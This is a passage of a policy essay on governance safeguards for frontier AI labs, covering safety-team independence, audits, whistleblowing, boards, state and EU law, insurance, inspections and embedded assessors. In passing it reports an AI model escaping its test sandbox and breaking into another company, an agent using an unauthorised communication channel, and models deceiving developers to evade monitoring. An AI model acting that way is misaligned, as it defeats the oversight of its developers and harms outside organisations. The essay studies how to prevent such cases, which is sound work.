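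The guidelines also require staff to be able to trace how they have used a misaligned model, for example to produce training data or grade another model, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Without those records, a team could stop a bad training run and still pass its effects on to the next model.

### Who does the safety team answer to?

An independent safety function is a team that can delay or stop work and does not report to the managers responsible for delivery. It counters the effect of rewards for launching on time, since its members lose nothing if a launch is delayed. It may also notice that precautions have gradually weakened when the people doing the work have got used to the change.

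OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that in July the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became Vice President of Research and Safety. It was the second such merger in less than two years. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a commentary on the change, notes that Glaese reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Chen's memo to staff acknowledged that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence".

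The following month OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and moved its work to other groups. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, attributes the news to the Financial Times.

There is a reasonable case for combining safety and research. Safety staff who work beside researchers hear about problems sooner and can change how a model learns, while a separate department may not see the model until it is nearly finished. Poor communication kept the May warning from OpenAI's leaders, and another departmental boundary might have made communication worse. But if July's reporting lines still apply, the head of safety has to be willing to veto a run that matters to their own superiors. The other reviewers named in the guidelines are also research leaders.

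NASA's experience shows that an independent office can also fail. After the Challenger disaster, the agency created a safety office whose head reported directly to NASA's administrator. On 1 February 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven people. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had broken a hole in the wing during launch, and hot gas entered through it on the way back.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found much the same pattern as in 1986. The design rules did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Managers were also trying to finish a core part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some had a screensaver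 that counted down to the date.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing, and managers did not get any. The engineers then had to show that the foam strike was dangerous without the pictures that might have shown it. Safety staff attended the meetings but did little to challenge the reasoning.

According to the Board, the reforms had given NASA a safety office at headquarters but left safety staff elsewhere dependent on the shuttle programme for money. The Board recommended a separate engineering authority, with its own funding, that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Before Challenger, such an authority could have refused the waivers that the booster manager granted himself.

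NASA's later record is better, though still ambiguous. In June 2006 its chief engineer and chief safety officer both formally declared the shuttle Discovery not ready to launch, because foam could still come off one part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. Discovery came back safely. This time, the person who made the decision knew about the objection and had to answer it.

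### Who checks that anyone follows the rules?

Even a good procedure can turn into a habit of filling in forms, so internal auditors check what staff actually do. In a well-designed company they report to the board, which helps counter structural secrecy. At the telecommunications company WorldCom in 2002, the finance chief asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, to postpone a review of the accounts. Cooper went to the board's audit committee instead, and her team uncovered $3.8 billion in false accounting. The fraud had already been going on for more than a year, so the auditors could only limit the damage.

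Auditing AI safety would be harder than auditing accounts, because AI developers have few agreed standards to check against. Under OpenAI's guidelines, auditors should have enough access to verify a safety case, and the board's safety committee should be able to read it. An auditor could start with simple questions, such as how many test runs had no monitor last month and who approved them.

Anthropic divides oversight of its safety policy among several people. Williams and Freund describe a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, and an outside reviewer, who checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. In 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer. Someone that senior is hard for other executives to ignore, but he also helps lead the research he is supposed to check and owns a large stake in the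 company. The yearly review covers procedure, so a bad decision could pass if everyone had taken the right steps.

### Stopping work and reporting problems

Some hazardous workplaces let any worker stop the job. Any sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck, for example, can stop flights. At Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the production line stops if they can't fix it quickly. Workers with this authority don't have to spend time persuading a manager, and they can see that the company expects some delays.

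But people use this authority only if they recognise the danger. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had authority to stop work. On 20 April 2010 the crew ran a pressure test that should have warned them that oil and gas could enter the well. They explained away the odd reading and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

OpenAI's on-call staff also seem to have judged on 27 June that they did not need to stop the test, so more authority would probably have changed little. A rule written beforehand might have done more, such as one requiring staff to stop any test in which an agent uses a communication channel they did not give it. With such a rule, the person on call does not have to judge, late at night, whether strange behaviour is dangerous.

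Staff who notice slower problems need a way to report them to someone who can act. Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, which should reduce the fear of annoying a superior. Stubben and Welch (2020) studied internal reporting systems at more than a thousand US companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. A rise of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years. This may be because well-run companies encourage more reports, but the result is still evidence against treating a lack of reports as a good sign.

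Anonymity is weak protection in a small team, where a manager can guess who knew about a problem. Confidentiality agreements can also undermine a reporting channel. In 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that such agreements prevented them from raising concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories gave few details about those concerns.

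In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They also write that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, treats the dismissals as evidence against self-policing.

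The letter gives only the researchers' side, and they may be wrong about how their colleagues feel. But the request for clear rules is sensible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because staff who do not know exactly what the company forbids will avoid many conversations it would have allowed.

### Protected budgets and pay for safety

A protected budget counters the capability trap and everyday competition for chips. In the earlier example, a team moved 10 of its 20 maintenance hours to shipping. A rule protecting those hours would have lowered the team's output by 17 units over the first three quarters, but output would have stayed at 80 a quarter instead of falling to 45.

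OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power did not grow with the company, and outsiders could not check whether the team got its share. Anthropic has promised no minimum. A company could avoid some of these problems by including monitoring in the computing budget for the work it covers. If monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as that work, the software that schedules test runs could reject any request that doesn't include the extra fifth. The monitoring budget would then grow with the company, and nobody would have to ask for it separately.

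Paying people for safety is more difficult. The engineer with 50 hours a week spent *v/b* hours on precautions, where *v* is concern for safety and *b* is the reward for an hour of shipping. If the company adds a reward *a* for each hour of precautions, the engineer gives up only *b − a* by moving an hour from shipping to safety, and so spends *v/(b − a)* hours on precautions. With *v* = 20 and *b* = 4, a safety reward of 3 raises the time spent on precautions from 5 hours to 20.

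Tying pay to safety works only if the company can measure useful safety work. The drilling contractor Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, and nine of the 11 people killed in the rig's 2010 explosion were its employees. Transocean still called 2010 its best year for safety and paid its executives bonuses partly on that basis, because its formula used overall rates of injuries and incidents. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. An AI developer that paid staff for closing alarms or completing tests could make the same mistake, since staff can close an alarm without investigating it.

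The company can get the same 20 hours without measuring safety by cutting the reward for shipping from 4 to 1. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, this approach is better when the neglected work is hard to measure. But a company in a race may be reluctant to give less credit for launches.

OpenAI's plan relies more on judgement than on numbers. Leaders' reviews are supposed to consider their safety cases and their response to incidents. This is harder to manipulate than an injury rate, but the result depends on who conducts the review. A leader whose rating suffers after an incident also has a reason to call the next one a minor fault. The company could discourage this by punishing late reports more severely than incidents.

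### Can a board or a trust resist investors?

A board of directors can replace the chief executive, which no safety team can do. In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to the mission instead of to investors. It tried to replace the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, when four of its six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to Tech Brew, they alleged, among other things, that he had deceived them about safety protocols.

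OpenAI's directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

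This episode involved more than a conflict between profit and safety. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in 2024 that the previous board fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who removed him, has said that he gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors explained so little at the time that staff had almost nothing to weigh against losing their leader and possibly their money.

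The directors' power depended on people who could leave, and partly on information from the man they wanted to remove. Investors can also weaken a safety promise before anyone tries to act on it. OpenAI's Charter promised to help a rival that was ahead, and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made that promise his main safety demand in the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. Tech Brew reports that as the deal closed, he learned that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a rival.

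OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, a narrower power that should be easier to use. When the company set up the committee in May 2024, its members included Altman, whose decisions it would most need to question, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. It is now a committee of the nonprofit's board, led by Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance. It had also delayed other models by asking for more information.

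Those delays are better evidence than the committee's written powers, though their length and causes are not public. The critics found no sign that the committee has its own staff. Its members work part-time, and all except Kolter also sit on the board of the business they oversee. The restructuring terms gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and it had not done so by September. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

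Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to counter pressure from investors. Its trustees can appoint a majority of the board, so they have the most influence before a dispute, when they can choose directors who will ask hard questions.

The trust could still face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. If directors stopped a profitable launch, staff with around $250 billion in shares and options might side with the investors. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, they might not need to threaten to leave. But many staff worry about the technology and might support a pause if the directors explained it well. The trust has not yet faced such a conflict in public.

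### The monitoring team is told to launch

Suppose a rival has announced a new model, and the vice president in charge of the launch moves the date up to Friday. Some test runs remain, and the monitor will not be ready to cover them for another ten days. The vice president tells the team to finish the runs without it.

At a company with none of these arrangements, the team's manager raises the problem in a meeting. The vice president sympathises and promises to add the monitor after the launch. Nobody writes the promise down. An engineer who is still worried considers messaging the chief executive but decides that the manager has already made the point.

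The tests go well and the company releases the model on Friday. The next week it gives the chips meant for the monitor to a new feature. Three months later a new manager looks up how the last launch worked and plans the next one the same way.

At the second company, the safety case lists the monitor as one reason the tests are safe, so the team cannot run the tests without the monitor unless it writes a new case. The engineer assigned to dissent asks when anyone last checked that the test environment had no internet connection, and nobody knows. The head of safety, whose budget and promotion do not depend on the vice president, vetoes the remaining runs.

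The vice president appeals to the chief executive with a fair argument. In the earlier example, a year without the monitor caused $30 million of avoidable expected harm. Ten days without it would cause about $820,000, and delaying a major launch by ten days could easily cost more. So a short gap might be acceptable even to someone who counted all the harm to outsiders.

They agree on an exception. Staff first check the connection, which takes an afternoon. They then run the ordinary programming tests unmonitored, but run the hacking tests only once the monitor is available, and the company will switch off the model's hacking features until those tests are finished. The model comes out on Monday instead of Friday. After ten days, the scheduling software will block any run without a monitor unless the reviewers approve a new exception, and internal audit will report each exception to the board's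 committee.

The biggest difference between the companies is that on the eleventh day, the gap stays open at the first unless someone decides to close it, and closes at the second unless someone decides to keep it open.

The second company could still fail to keep its precautions in place. The reviewers might renew the exception every ten days until it becomes normal, though the committee would see the number of renewals rising. The chief executive might overrule the head of safety and then choose a more accommodating successor. If the committee meets once a quarter and relies on the chief executive's summary, it may learn of the dispute only after the runs have finished, and people outside the company may never find out.

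## Which outside rules change the calculation?

Outside rules can change what a company stands to lose by agreeing when a vice president asks for test runs without a monitor. In the earlier example, the monitor cost $10 million a year and saved the company $3 million, so a rule would have to make skipping it at least $7 million a year more expensive. A fine could do that, and so could making the company pay for more of the harm. Inspectors and whistleblowers raise the chance that somebody finds out the monitor was skipped. If a rule also binds rivals, the company loses less ground to them by being careful.

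### What the law requires now

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, point out that the United States has no federal requirement to report on models that developers use internally, or on incidents involving them. Some states have passed their own laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must:

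- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state a regular summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- report critical safety incidents;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

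New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't wait until an investigation ends to report it.

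The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
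|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a risky model | None | None | Yes |

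California's maximum fine is $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Even if the company with the $10 million monitor were certain to be fined that much, it would still be $6 million better off without the monitor. If the company had $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, and a 2.4% yearly chance of paying it would be enough to make the monitor worth keeping. Both calculations assume that the law requires the monitor. None of these laws mentions one specifically, so in the American states, whether it is required depends largely on what the company has written in its own framework.

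Under the state laws, a developer can now be fined for ignoring its published framework, which gives it a reason not to drift from its written rules. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can use these to apply the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed. But the threat of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less. Within eight weeks of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, though there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

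OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirements in California and Europe, and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond them. A regulator's check on whether OpenAI follows the first may therefore cover little of what it promises in the more ambitious second. The ban on misleading statements narrows this gap somewhat. Still, a company could comply fully with a framework that requires little of it.

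In California and New York, the revenue threshold spares small companies most of the paperwork that critics of regulation often worry they can't afford. Smaller developers of frontier models have only to publish basic facts, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. The concern is more serious in Europe, because the EU's threshold for computing power is ten times lower and does not depend on revenue.

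### An incident below the threshold

State laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, says the incident would not have triggered reporting in California, Illinois or New York. Covino and colleagues say only that it "likely" falls below the thresholds.

The definitions in California and New York explain why. A critical safety incident involves one of the following:

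- theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

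The Hugging Face incident caused no deaths, and there is no sign of damage on that scale. The last category comes closest to covering it, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. The lawyer would still have to show that the incident had made a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer also initially judges for itself whether it has to report.

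A report might not have revealed much anyway. California and New York ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI could have provided all four without mentioning the warnings in May and June. The EU's law has a different gap, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market.

OpenAI itself has proposed a narrower duty that would cover the incident. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that developers should have to notify any organisation whose security their models bypass during development or testing, if the models materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information. Developers would have to notify victims whatever the size of the loss, but they would not have to report anything in the weeks before the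 break-in, when a report could have prevented it.

Members of the US Congress have also proposed rules for frontier AI, but none of these proposals is law. Lehane wrote in September that several serious proposals were taking shape, and that OpenAI expected to support a bill that materially raised standards. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting, but only for the few companies that develop the most capable models.

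OpenAI now supports some California bills that it previously declined to endorse, a change Lehane attributes to the recent jump in capabilities. Its support for rules that would also bind its rivals is mildly encouraging. But general support for regulation commits a company to very little, so its position on the details of a particular bill would be better evidence.

### Making the company pay for the harm

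Liability can raise the share of the harm that a company bears, because victims can sue without waiting for a regulator to impose a fine. The company in the example would gain by buying the monitor if it bore more than a third of the harm.

New York's law gives victims no new right to sue over violations, though it leaves their existing rights unchanged. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when the industry has few agreed standards. Strict liability would require the victim to show only that the model caused the harm. It would also give the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, because the developer would have to pay for the harm even if it had followed normal practice.

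Liability also depends on victims knowing what happened, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked didn't know. A duty to notify victims would make liability more effective, even if breaking it carried no fine.

Liability still fails when the company can't pay. The law can address this by requiring insurance, as Texas did for oil drillers. Suppose the company in the example were liable for the full $2 billion and had to insure all of it. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $40 million a year without the monitor, but could charge as little as $10 million with it. Spending $10 million on the monitor could then save the company $30 million in premiums.

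If the insurer couldn't tell whether the monitor was running, it would have to charge the same premium either way. The company would then have even less reason to buy the monitor than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for the accident. Economists call this effect moral hazard. According to Trout, insurers try to counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, adjusting premiums to the customer's own risk, inspecting, refusing cover, or declining to pay when the customer has broken the terms. Insurance makes people more careful overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

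Insurers do not always make the effort. Trout notes that some have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Setting the right premium for AI would also be unusually hard. If ten developers each had a 2% yearly chance of a serious accident, there would be a 36% chance that none of them had one in five years. At 0.5%, the chance would be 78%. After five years without an accident, an insurer would still have little idea which risk it was covering, although the higher one should cost four times as much to insure.

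Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The law would bar a developer from relying on its own insurance company. A single insurer has no competitor to undercut, and the members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to insist on inspections. The proposal would leave the worst disasters largely uncovered, since no insurer could pay for them. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

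### Who may report a missing precaution?

Fines and lawsuits both depend on somebody finding out that a company skipped a precaution. If the possible fine is $300 million and the chance of paying it is 1% a year, the expected fine for skipping the monitor is $3 million a year, which is too little to change the decision. If letting staff safely report the missing monitor raised that chance to 3%, the expected fine would be $9 million a year, and the company would save money by buying the monitor.

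SB 53 protects some of those staff if they have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and it may not use a contract to stop them from reporting it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

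The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed an unmonitored test might not qualify. The list of people staff may report to also leaves out journalists and outside researchers, so the law would not provide the clear rules on working with outside safety organisations that OpenAI's dismissed researchers requested. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU's act extends Europe's general whistleblower protection to people who report violations of the act.

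### Do inspections work?

The best evidence comes from California's workplace safety agency, which chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random for inspection. Random choice matters because agencies often inspect a workplace after an accident or complaint, which makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%.

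Levine and colleagues found no detectable effect on jobs, sales, credit ratings or business survival. Because the study looked only at single-site businesses, this offers some reassurance about the burden on smaller companies. A sample of this size could still miss a modest effect.

Inspectors of AI companies would have a harder job than California's inspectors, who had detailed rules to check. Injuries in California were also common enough for researchers to count, whereas a serious AI accident may not happen for years. Researchers would therefore need to measure something that comes earlier, such as the share of test runs without a monitor or the number of alarms that nobody investigated.

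Regulators would also depend on the industry's expertise, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, and would struggle to match what AI developers pay. Private organisations could do the inspections instead, but somebody would have to choose and pay them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much that choice can matter. Certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system on about half of 473 plants for two years. They made four changes:

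- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had other people repeat a sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

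The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, so honest reports might have had less effect if nobody had been ready to act on them.

The experiment does not show how much each of the four changes contributed. Two honest experts can also disagree about whether an AI model is trying to deceive its developer, whereas a smoke measurement has a right answer. But the experiment did not rely on finding more honest people, and AI companies now choose most of the outsiders who examine them.

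### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside researchers have usually tested AI models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded assessor works inside the company and can examine models during training, along with the monitors and procedures applied to them.

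In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce describes its own agreement in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

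| Assessor | What it examines | Scale and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR, which studies what AI models can do and how they behave | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that its own monitors missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a later study of the monitors is planned |
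| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI may give assessors unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant the request. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale,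 said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides devices and office space. It must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

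If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it first raises the issue with its contact there. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly.

**Publication.** OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information, but Apollo's terms specify that it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organisations can tell readers when these limits affected their conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee will receive its full report.

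The last restriction matters because the Hugging Face incident came mainly from an internal model. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, the committee would know but the public would not. The arrangement can therefore reduce structural secrecy inside OpenAI, but it does less to increase the consequences of ignoring a warning.

Transluce has one clear advantage over the old system in Gujarat because it takes no fee. But OpenAI chose the assessors, approves Transluce's staff and controls future access. Transluce hopes to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, and it could lose the access it needs if it offends OpenAI. Goodfire is in an even more awkward position because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

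A short pilot also gives assessors little time to see whether a company drifts from its precautions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate problems. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right, since nobody required OpenAI to admit assessors. According to NPR, a recent report by outside evaluators on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research has also prompted new concern in the field.

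A closer copy of the Gujarat system would have a public body assign assessors and pay them from a levy on developers. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its new AI office, so a levy is plausible. A second organisation could reread a sample of the same test records, which might catch errors like the incomplete search that missed one of Anthropic's incidents. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few organisations have the necessary skills and they specialise in different problems.

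When Lehane wrote in September, two California bills on AI assessors were awaiting the governor's decision. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for the independence and transparency of AI auditors. Such standards are important because, as CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns, a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, an executive could justify a launch by citing a favourable assessment that didn't cover what was being launched.

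### Slowing down together

Even a well-inspected company may fall behind while its rivals carry on. In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers called for the industry to pace its progress, starting with embedded evaluators, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain kinds of research and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once adequate safeguards were in place. Because everyone would pause, the developer that reported the danger would not fall behind for doing so.

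That would remove much of the reason to avoid finding a problem, but each company could gain by secretly continuing. In the earlier two-company example, each got 10 if both were careful, and a company got 12 if only it was careless. Suppose a company caught cheating gets 8 instead. If its rival keeps to the agreement, a company gains on average by cheating only if inspectors catch fewer than half of all cheats.

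Catching companies that broke an agreement to pause would be difficult. An outsider might see that a data centre is using a lot of electricity, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Companies could also use a pause to run small experiments and stock up on chips, then make up the lost time quickly. Embedded assessors could check training records at every participating company, which is probably the best reason for the companies to accept deeper access than OpenAI has offered so far. It would help if the agreement named specific activities, such as training runs above a certain size, because nobody can verify a promise to "slow down".

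Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, and US law treats such agreements with great suspicion. Felstead identifies possible problems with restricting output, dividing up markets, fixing prices and sharing sensitive commercial information. A pause looks most like a restriction on output. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

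Felstead adds that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating, even if they would win it. Until 2024, the US competition authorities had guidelines that recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing rules for sharing information and doing joint research. Lawmakers would need to keep any exemption narrow, since the leading developers could otherwise use a safety agreement to shut out a newcomer or keep prices high.

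A law that requires every developer to pause under the same conditions would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. US law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a rule, even where agreeing on the same limit themselves would be legally risky.

Laws and agreements don't automatically apply to developers in other countries. New York's act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, and the EU's covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Foreign companies that want customers in those places therefore have a reason to comply. A developer that stays out of those markets can ignore the rules, and people there may still be able to download its models. The longer a pause lasts, the more such a developer can catch up, so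 a delay of a few weeks to fix a test environment needs far less international agreement than a halt of several years.
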